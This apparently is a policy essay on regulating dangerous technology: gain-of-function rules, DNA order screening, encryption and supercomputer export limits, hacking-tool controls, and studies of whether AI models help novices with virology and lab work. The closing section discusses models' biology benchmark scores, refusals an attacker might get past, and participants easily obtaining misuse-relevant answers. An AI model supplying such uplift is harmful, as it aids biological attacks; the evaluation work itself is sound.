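American policy then moved towards reviewing research before experiments began. In March 2012, the government told its agencies to review any research they funded that involved one of 15 listed agents and one of seven listed effects. A 2014 policy gave universities similar duties. After several accidents at federal laboratories that year, the government paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 projects, though NIH later exempted ten of them.

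The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing proposals before funding them if the work could create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen". Only three projects went through this review in its first four years. Critics took this as a sign that the definition was too narrow or that the funders, who decided which projects to send, did not want to find any. But the number may also have been low because very few scientists proposed such work. A policy published in May 2024 covered many more pathogens and combined the separate systems into one.

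On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a replacement. Scientists still dispute whether research caused the COVID-19 pandemic, but suspicion that it did had increased support for tighter rules. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. The University of Maine's *Research Compliance* reports that NIH ended support for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics saw too little pandemic risk to justify halting the tuberculosis research, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

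The U.S. Government issued the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026. The policy bans federal funding for research that seeks one of the seven outcomes in the table, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if the result could seriously harm society. It covers any organism that can cause harm, whereas earlier policies relied on lists. Research that might reach one of the outcomes needs approval from a new independent board, which should usually decide within 90 days. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Purely computational work, including the design of new organisms with AI, remains legal unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

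Dropping the lists fixes one of their worst faults, since a scientist can no longer avoid review by working on an unlisted organism. But it replaces a simple check of whether an organism is listed with two judgements of probability. The policy forbids experiments with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome and sends those with a "non-trivial likelihood" of one to the board, but it puts no number on either phrase. If one panel thinks substantial means 5% and another thinks it means 30%, the first will treat an experiment with a 10% risk as forbidden and the second won't.

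The policy's vagueness worries people on both sides of the debate. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned that stopping several of these broad categories of work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers said the country should instead spend money on making the research safer, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

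The policy does not prohibit developing vaccines and treatments. Reviewers should weigh medical benefits against possible harm, and urgent work can get a decision within 30 days. But these concessions help only scientists who apply. If 50,000 proposals a year each needed an extra hour of paperwork, the work would fill about 25 full-time jobs, a modest burden if it prevents even a small chance of a pandemic. The greater harm would come from scientists giving up useful projects because they can't predict how the policy will apply and could lose five years of funding if they guess wrong. Nobody has measured that harm yet.

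Much of the system was not yet in place in late November 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, reported that the suspended projects would stay suspended until NIH set out its own requirements.

Rules on experiments affect expertise differently from pathogen lists because they apply to people who already have it. Few novices could do the bird flu experiments, and even fewer would have applied for NIH funding to do them. The rules are meant to keep experts from discovering more dangerous methods that others might then copy. They don't restrict knowledge that is already public, and experts with private funding can mostly ignore them.

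### Checking orders for DNA

The 2002 poliovirus experiment also showed that a list of controlled organisms is easier to evade if someone can buy the genetic instructions rather than the organism. Most laboratories order DNA from companies, which build it to the customer's design. By the mid-2000s, companies were developing software to check their orders, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In 2009, some of the largest suppliers formed a consortium with a common screening procedure, years before any government required one.

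DNA suppliers screen orders by comparing them with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, and by checking that customers are who they claim to be. If an order matches, a person asks what the DNA is for and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. The supplier keeps a record and reports orders it cannot explain. A vaccine laboratory can therefore still get the DNA of a dangerous virus, but someone with no institution and no plausible purpose should not.

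Short pieces of DNA are harder to judge because dangerous microbes have harmless relatives that inherited many of the same genes. A long piece usually contains enough differences to show which microbe it came from, but a short one may be identical in both. Two unrelated sequences of 50 letters will practically never match by accident, since DNA's four letters allow 4^50, or about 10^30, sequences of that length. Laboratories also order huge numbers of very short pieces for routine tests, and checking all of them would raise suppliers' costs.

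The American government's 2009 draft guidance therefore proposed screening only orders of at least 200 letters. Some suppliers wanted a minimum of 1,000, but more commenters objected that 200 had no scientific basis and that most companies already screened every order. The government agreed that the limit was "not scientifically justified" and dropped it for double-stranded DNA, the form in which suppliers sell whole genes. It left out short single strands because making a dangerous organism from them was harder and screening them would burden the companies that sold them.

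The length limit therefore reflected the skill needed to use a piece of DNA as well as the danger it posed. Officials could exempt short pieces as long as few people could turn them into anything dangerous. As techniques for joining DNA improved, people with the same skill could start from shorter pieces, so the limit had to come down to give the same protection. The government's 2024 framework brought back the 200-letter limit as a first stage and planned to reduce it to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

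The May 2025 order called for a new version of that framework within 90 days. It came 15 months late, on 5 November 2026, and kept the limit of 50. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Suppliers vouched for themselves under the 2024 framework, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now test the screening systems, including by trying to get dangerous orders past them. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.

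Scientists with NIH grants must buy DNA from approved suppliers starting in July 2027, and must do the same for synthesisers starting in October 2027. Until then, the older requirements apply.

### Who has to comply

The American rule applies to buyers with federal research money, and to suppliers only if they want to sell to those buyers. By one estimate, about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That figure is a poor measure of the security risk, because a terrorist is unlikely to be using a federal grant. The rule protects against terrorists only if suppliers also screen their private customers, and NTI points out that nothing requires them to.

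Some probably will, since running two systems is a nuisance. Others sell only to private customers and can undercut their competitors by not screening. Major American suppliers have asked Congress for a law that covers everyone, partly so that companies that screen are no longer at a disadvantage. Bills in both houses, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would create such a law, but they will lapse in January 2027 unless the present Congress passes them first.

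Rules elsewhere are no stricter so far. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), in place since October 2024, sets expectations for suppliers, customers and makers of benchtop machines, but it is not law. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states approve it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a map of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, of which only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify, though some of the others may screen without advertising it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad because foreign companies want American customers.

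Suppliers that screen orders can still miss dangerous ones. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Making a virus from the pieces would have taken considerable skill, but the result is a good reason for NIST to test suppliers instead of relying on their assurances.

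Kevin Esvelt, who led that work, welcomes the November 2026 policy because it makes misuse harder, but he thinks a limit of 50 letters still leaves a gap. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) summarises Gronvall's complaints that laboratories already own many benchtop machines the policy does not reach, and that scientists can alter organisms without ordering a whole new sequence. Gronvall supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural epidemics. Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part on time.

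Screening may never block an order from an expert who can rework an existing organism, but a novice is more likely to need a supplier that does not screen. In Righetti's AI scenario, screening cut the annual chance of an epidemic from 1.13% to 0.32% by stopping most of the capable non-biologists. If half of them found a supplier that does not screen, the chance would be about 0.7%.

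## Encryption, computers and hacking tools: limits on software and computing power

Software is harder to restrict than dangerous DNA, which people usually have to order from a supplier who can refuse, because anyone who has a program can give someone else a copy. The United States and its allies have nevertheless tried to limit exports of encryption, fast computers and hacking tools. Computers are physical objects, so they are easier to control than software, but they improved so quickly that a limit meant for supercomputers could cover ordinary desktops within a decade.

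### Forty bits

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so adding one bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-bit keys, and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. If the method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper must try keys one at a time, and on average will find the right one after trying about half of them.

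In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition. People could use it freely within the United States, but companies generally needed a State Department licence to export it. In 1992, the government agreed with the software industry to apply much lighter rules to mass-market programs with 40-bit keys.

The government wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to keep reading foreign messages. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), senior officials accepted that the agencies would gradually lose this ability and hoped to delay the loss. The report found no analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and describes the number as probably a political compromise.

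A 40-bit limit made sense only while American intelligence could search a trillion keys and ordinary criminals could not. In the summer of 1995, Damien Doligez of the French research institute INRIA broke a 40-bit message in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in the same time with one $83,000 graphics computer. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000.

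| Machine | Keys tried per second | Time to try every 40-bit key | Time to try every 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's graphics computer, 1996 | 830,000 | 15 days | About 2,750 years |
| EFF's purpose-built machine, 1998 | 90 billion | 12 seconds | 9 days |

If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, 16 extra bits should protect a message for another 24 years. The EFF's machine cost about three times as much as the student's but was about 100,000 times as fast, mainly because its chips only tested keys. A forecast based on the price of ordinary computers would have badly overestimated how long a 56-bit key would be safe.

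### Why the encryption limits fell

American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and many found it cheaper to sell one version with weak encryption everywhere than to maintain two versions. Netscape put stronger encryption in its boxed browser than in the downloadable one, but far more Americans used the download. The export rule therefore weakened security inside the United States, and some of that weakness remained after the rule ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick browsers into using the old export-grade encryption, which many websites still supported.

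The government had tried to reduce these drawbacks through a form of tiered access. Banks could get encryption of any strength for financial transactions, and American firms could usually get a licence to use strong encryption in their foreign offices. But the National Research Council committee heard about a multinational that could not easily encrypt its files at an office in China because a Chinese company owned the site. Intruders broke in and apparently copied the files.

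The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government then relaxed the limits. In October 1996, President Clinton announced that the Commerce Department would take over export controls on commercial encryption. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add "key recovery" within two years, so that a third party would hold a spare key that the police could obtain. Businesses and privacy groups objected, and the government dropped this requirement in 1998. In September 1999, it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to nearly all non-government buyers after a technical review, except in seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism. It issued the detailed rules in January 2000.

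By then, pressure to relax the rules had built up from several directions. A survey had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, so buyers could go elsewhere, though some foreign products were poor, including one that accepted single-character keys. Online shopping had made encryption part of everyday commerce, and bills in Congress would have forced the government to relax the rules further. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) reports that the European Union abolished its internal controls in 2000 and that the United States then eased exports to EU countries to match.

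The rules also had a legal weakness, because people publish encryption programs as well as run them. The State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a book of encryption programs but not a disk containing the same programs. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program as a graduate student, and Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post programs online for his course. Both argued that requiring a licence to publish violated freedom of speech.

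In May 1999, a federal appeals court agreed with Bernstein that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court later decided to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became a lasting precedent. In April 2000, another appeals court held in Junger's case that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It did not decide whether the export rules were lawful. Other judges had upheld the rules on the grounds that a program performs a function as well as expressing ideas. American law therefore leaves some doubt about whether the government can restrict the source code of dangerous software.

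### A threshold between two moving lines

Fast computers help states design weapons, break codes and detect submarines, so the United States began restricting their export during the Cold War. In the 1990s, it measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Commerce Department raised its threshold for a high-performance computer from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994 (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*).

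The Commerce and Defense Departments then commissioned a study of how to choose the threshold. In *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University report, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that an export limit is justified only if an important military task requires a fast computer, some country of concern could carry out that task if it had one, and the government can keep such computers from that country.

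To choose a numerical limit, Goodman and colleagues first looked for the fastest computers that the government could not control. Large machines that the maker sells directly to a few customers are fairly easy to track, but small ones that thousands of people buy through dealers and can upgrade themselves are not. A limit below the speed of the fastest uncontrollable computers would burden sellers without stopping determined buyers, so they used that speed as the lower bound and put it at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. If a country of concern had already been making faster computers of its own, their speed would have been the lower bound.

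They then looked for the least demanding military task above that line. They asked people who did such work how slow a computer could be and still produce results in time to be useful. A missile warning has to arrive within seconds or minutes, while an aircraft designer can wait overnight. The least demanding tasks in one group of weapons research needed about 7,000 MTOPS, and those in a group of military operations needed about 10,000.

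The threshold belongs between the two lines, here from 5,000 to 7,000. A cautious government would choose a number near the bottom of that range. One that cared more about trade could go to just under 7,000, because selling computers in that range would not make any of the known tasks possible. It could go even higher if many customers wanted slightly faster machines and those machines would make only one or two military tasks possible.

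Both lines move, however, because better software slowly reduces the speed a task needs, while the speed of uncontrollable computers rises quickly. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which would put it above the speeds at which both groups of tasks begin. They recommended recalculating the lines at least once a year and accepted that if the gap closed, this kind of limit would no longer be justified.

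This is a much better way to choose a threshold than the bargaining that probably produced the 40-bit limit, and it could work for other technologies. But it depends on good estimates of both lines, and the Stanford researchers had only about three months. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticised them in *Export Controls* (1998) for offering no empirical evidence that computers at these speeds were uncontrollable. They also had not assessed what countries such as China could do with faster computers, although the government had asked them to. The study's principal author replied that the government had not collected enough data.

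A computer's speed was also only a proxy for danger. A 1998 Energy Department study, summarised by GAO, found that fast computers help much more with nuclear weapons if a country already has nuclear test data. China stood to gain the most. A new nuclear state would probably build simple weapons, for which personal computers were good enough.

### Limits that followed the market

In January 1996, the government sorted countries into four tiers. Allies needed no licence, and countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and about 50 others were in the third tier, where the limit at first depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military. The limits for this tier then rose quickly:

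| Date of change | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The first civilian limit matched the top of the Stanford range. Officials could not explain to GAO why they had set the military limit at 2,000, well below the speed judged controllable in the study. Computer export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997.

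The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 rules. Officials also had to check computers after they were sold, and in January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections. Some were for machines no longer fast enough to need a licence.

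By August 2000, the limit had also passed 20,000 MTOPS, where the Stanford study had found research uses important enough to national security to warrant strict controls. In a 1999 report to Congress, the government acknowledged that the computers it was releasing had military uses that would have justified controls if they had not been so widely available.

In *Export Controls*, Senate testimony on behalf of GAO, Johnson (2000) pointed out that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The Stanford study offered only loose guidance, suggesting, for example, that tracking might become difficult after anywhere from 200 to several thousand sales. Without a definition, Congress could not tell whether officials had raised a limit because they had to or because manufacturers wanted them to. The limits did correspond to particular products. Officials based the 1999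 military limit on computers with four or eight Pentium processors, which they expected to be on sale a year later, and the 190,000 limit matched a popular server with 32 Itanium processors.

GAO found some evidence that the government had given up too early on controlling computer exports. In 1998, subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas computer market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had export controls like the American ones. Countries such as China therefore had few unrestricted foreign sources of computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS.

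Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that licensing individual machines no longer worked, because buyers could link many slower computers into a cluster. It reports that people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. Both findings can be right, because a government may be able to control complete fast computers even if it cannot control computing power.

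Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, users had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data by hand. The limit on complete machines therefore still gave some protection against buyers who lacked the skill to run a cluster.

In December 2005, the countries that coordinate export controls agreed to replace MTOPS with a new measure, adjusted peak performance, and the United States adopted it in 2006. The new measure still rated speed, so regulators could not tell from it how a buyer would use a computer. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's case for the new limit again did not fully cover foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security. Some of the same problems apply to thresholds on the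 computing power used to train AI models.

### Hacking tools and the people who fix flaws

During the Arab Spring of 2011, activists discovered that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. Britain and France responded by proposing new controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on a common list of sensitive exports. Members added "intrusion software" to the list in 2013. Each country writes and enforces its own rules, and the others cannot veto a sale.

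The definition described intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to extract or change data or make a program follow outside instructions. The restrictions applied to products used to create, deliver or operate this software, and to the technology needed to develop it. They were meant to catch companies that sold complete spying systems. They did not cover the software itself, so that researchers could still exchange samples of malicious programs.

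Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"*, argued that no clear line separates a program from the tools that make it. Programmers, including security researchers, constantly build tools to automate work they used to do by hand. A tool that automatically generates attacks, for example, can show developers which bugs are dangerous so they can fix those first. The Wassenaar controls would have restricted this kind of tool. The definition did exempt some finished products, such as debuggers, but Bratus and colleagues objected that researchers often make progress on components that would not qualify for the exemption.

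The first American draft made the problem worse. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The proposal covered proprietary research on security flaws and products that companies use to test their own defences. The Bureau, which handles export controls, would normally have refused licences for tools that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker. It admitted that it did not know how the rule would affect businesses, and asked researchers whether the rule would interfere with their work.

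Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, reports that under a draft US export rule, a researcher might have needed a licence to send an attack program abroad, or even to share one with a foreign colleague in the United States. Researchers often write such programs to prove to a software company that a flaw is real. Even Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls on surveillance technology, thought the draft lacked clear protection for research.

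WannaCry began spreading 28 days after the exploit it used was leaked. If getting a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw took a month, attackers could strike before the company heard about it.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft. American negotiators failed to persuade the other members to narrow the controls at the end of 2016, but succeeded in December 2017. The revised list exempted technology shared to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. It also limited one of the main controls to software for commanding and controlling intrusion software, and exempted updates authorised by a system's owner. Hinck thought it was still unclear whether the definition covered legitimate security products that people used for other purposes.

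The United States did not issue its own rule until October 2021, and then delayed its start until March 2022. The rule was meant to curb sales of hacking tools to countries such as China and Russia, according to *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), a law firm's summary. An exception allows exports to most countries without a licence, but *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), by the law firm DLA Piper, warns that the exception depends so much on the facts of each sale that few exporters will be able to use it. The 2021 rule was far narrower than the 2015 draft, but a small company might still need a lawyer to tell whether it could share its work.

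### How much delay the limits bought

Limits on encryption, computers and hacking tools faced the same difficulties. Computing power kept getting cheaper, which made short keys easier to break and old limits on computer speed obsolete. People could copy software at almost no cost. Defenders also needed much of what the government was trying to keep from attackers, such as encryption for banks and hacking tools for security researchers. Each limit still had some effect.

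The National Research Council committee concluded that export controls had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption around the world. American companies dominated the software market, and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose products. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people could have downloaded a separate encryption program, but most did not bother. The controls worked mainly by making encryption inconvenient. Righetti's finding that people tend to give up as the required effort grows suggests that inconvenience can matter, but the controls could not stop major powers, which wrote their own encryption software.

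It is hard to say how much of the delay the rule caused. Most Americans did not use encryption in 1996 either, although they could legally have it at any strength. If the controls had been the main obstacle, Americans should have used it much more than foreigners did. The committee concluded that the controls and a general lack of interest in security were probably both responsible.

The delay is easier to estimate for computers. In January 1996, a civilian buyer in China needed a licence for a 70,000-MTOPS computer. By May 1999, a skilled team could link ordinary computers to reach that speed, and in January 2001 anyone there could buy a complete machine without a licence. The controls therefore held back skilled teams by about three years at most, and civilian buyers who needed a complete machine by up to five. The benefit was probably smaller than these delays suggest, because many important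 weapons did not need such speed. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter, for example, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer.

Because computers are physical objects, the government could sometimes undo a sale. After the United States refused to export computers for Russian nuclear work, Russia got 16 IBM machines anyway and installed them at a weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine, and after two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the computers to a commercial centre. A government could not recover an illegally exported program this way, because the buyer could keep a copy.

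The controls on hacking tools have worked best against companies, because authorities can search their offices and prosecute their managers. In 2016, Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments. In 2023, German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, a similar company, with selling its software to Turkey without a licence. But other European companies kept selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern governments after the EU adopted the controls. China and Israel are not members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, though Israel applies its lists. Licensing does even less to stop criminals, who can share tools without applying for a licence.

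A delay is justified only if someone can use the extra time. The computer controls gave the American military a few years to exploit its lead. The encryption limits gave intelligence agencies more time to read foreign messages, but the value of what they learned is mostly secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether it justified leaving millions of ordinary users with weaker protection.

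## Trials of whether AI gives people laboratory biology skills

A government that restricts an AI model to prevent biological attacks assumes that the model gives people skills they would otherwise lack. Early studies tested this only on paper. In 2024, RAND and OpenAI each had people plan biological attacks with and without a language model, and neither found a significant benefit from the models of the time, now far out of date. Researchers have since given models much harder questions and put novices with AI into real laboratories, with very different results.

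### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Its questions cover practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment went wrong, and include images. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects all the true ones.

Virologists answered questions in their own specialities to provide a human score for comparison. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, could use anything except language models and colleagues, and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields.

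Newer models score even higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a published document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported 57% for Claude Mythos Preview and 56% for Claude Mythos 5.

Strict marking helps explain why the experts scored only 22% on questions in their own field. A question counts as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If a question has five statements and mistakes are unrelated, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get all five right on about 22% of questions (0.74^5). Someone who is right 89% of the time will do so on about 56%. The best models are ahead of the virologists, but the difference in knowledge is smaller than the two-and-a-half-fold difference in scores suggests.

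Refusals also distort scores. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions on two of its other biology tests. If a model refuses half the questions and gets 60% of the others right, it scores 30% when testers count refusals as wrong and 60% when they exclude them. The higher score is the relevant one if an attacker can get past the refusals.

Anthropic treats any score above the virologists' 22.1% as notable. Models passed that mark in 2025, so passing it no longer distinguishes a worrying new model from an older one. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions across the field had also stopped being informative, and that recent progress was mostly on difficult questions that may matter more for real attacks.

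Models do worse when the questions look more like real work. In *LABBench2* (2026), which required them to write their own answers and find information in files, their accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on an earlier version of the test. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data. Many older tests instead use charts and images from published papers, which tend to leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images that scientists see every day.

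Some models can already do part of the physical work through a machine. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which joined pieces of DNA. Someone using a robot doesn't need steady hands, but still has to obtain the robot, load it and notice when something goes wrong.

A high score does not show that a novice could do laboratory work with AI help. In most of these tests, an expert has already identified the problem and described it in technical terms. A novice has to work out what to ask, recognise wrong answers and then carry out the correct procedure by hand.

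### Novices with AI at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could get good answers to biology problems from large language models (LLMs). The tasks were "in silico", meaning done on a computer, so the study did not test hands-on laboratory work. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test.

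Ten of the participants came from subjects such as English and philosophy. They alternated between using AI and using only the internet, so Zhang and colleagues could compare each person's performance with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, and Zhang and colleagues randomly chose who could use AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and check one model's answers against another's.

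Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts without AI on three of the four tests that the experts had taken.

The 4.16 multiplier probably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and questions. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts the underlying scores at 5% without AI and 17% with it, so even the novices with AI got most answers wrong. The ratio of those scores is about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues also report that scores rose about fourfold on the test where AI helped most, which would be odd if 4.16 were a plain average across all eight tests. It is safer to say that AI made the novices three or four times as accurate.

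The comparison with experts is also uneven. The experts had no AI and at most 30 minutes per question, while the novices had AI and, according to Zhang and colleagues, ample time. The result is good evidence that a novice with AI can match the answers of a specialist without it. It doesn't show whether specialists would again do better than novices if both used AI.

The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them, even though some participants had experience testing language models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not using AI as well as they could. If so, its effect could grow as people learn to use it, even if the models don't improve.

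Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. However, they were answering test questions, and a model might refuse more often if someone asked for help with an attack from start to finish.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Researchers can study how well people answer questions about a failed experiment much more easily than how well they carry out an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps people carry out laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates. Half studied a biological subject, about a third studied another science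 or technical subject, and the rest were from the humanities or other fields.

A statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Before this assignment, everyone took a four-hour class on using language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory between June and August 2025. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the programs that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

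The participants received no biology training beyond safety. Active Site gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The trial mainly measured how many people completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

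Most forecasters had expected AI to help a lot. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known:

| | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three tasks: Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All three tasks: median forecast | 12% | 27% |
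| All three tasks: result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell growing only: result | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it, compared with 8% and 16% for the superforecasters. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is to learn. There were only 17 of them, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

### Nine successes among 153 people

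Someone with a 40% chance of completing each of the three tasks has only a 6.4% chance of completing all three. Nine people did, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

The low completion rate greatly reduced the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect. Active Site chose the size of the trial to give 90% power, expecting many more people to succeed. At the success rate it found, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

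The result still limits how much these models could have helped. By a standard calculation, this split of nine successes is compatible with anything from a fall of about ten percentage points to a rise of about seven. Righetti's main AI scenario assumed a rise of ten points among STEM graduates, so the trial is evidence that mid-2025 models had not reached that level, at least with these tasks and in eight weeks.

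The internet group's 6.6% is also well above the 1% of STEM graduates who Righetti assumed could make a virus today. But the participants had an easier job than making a virus, because Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and let them do the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project.

The intermediate results were more favorable to AI. The AI group succeeded at growing cells more often and about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite significant across all participants (P = 0.059), but it was among those who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). Comparing four separate tasks gives nearly a one in five chance that at least one will look significant by luck, so this is only moderate evidence.

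Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and at 21 of them more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a few able people can raise their group's count at every step they pass. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance that AI helped at all at about 86%, but they chose this combined analysis after seeing the main result.

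A much smaller trial, published in December 2025, was similarly inconclusive. Researchers at Los Alamos gave some of ten laboratory employees with no bench experience an AI reasoning model and the others only the internet. They asked all ten to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The AI users did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ten people could hardly settle the matter, because with five in each group, even four successes against one would happen by luck about one time in ten.

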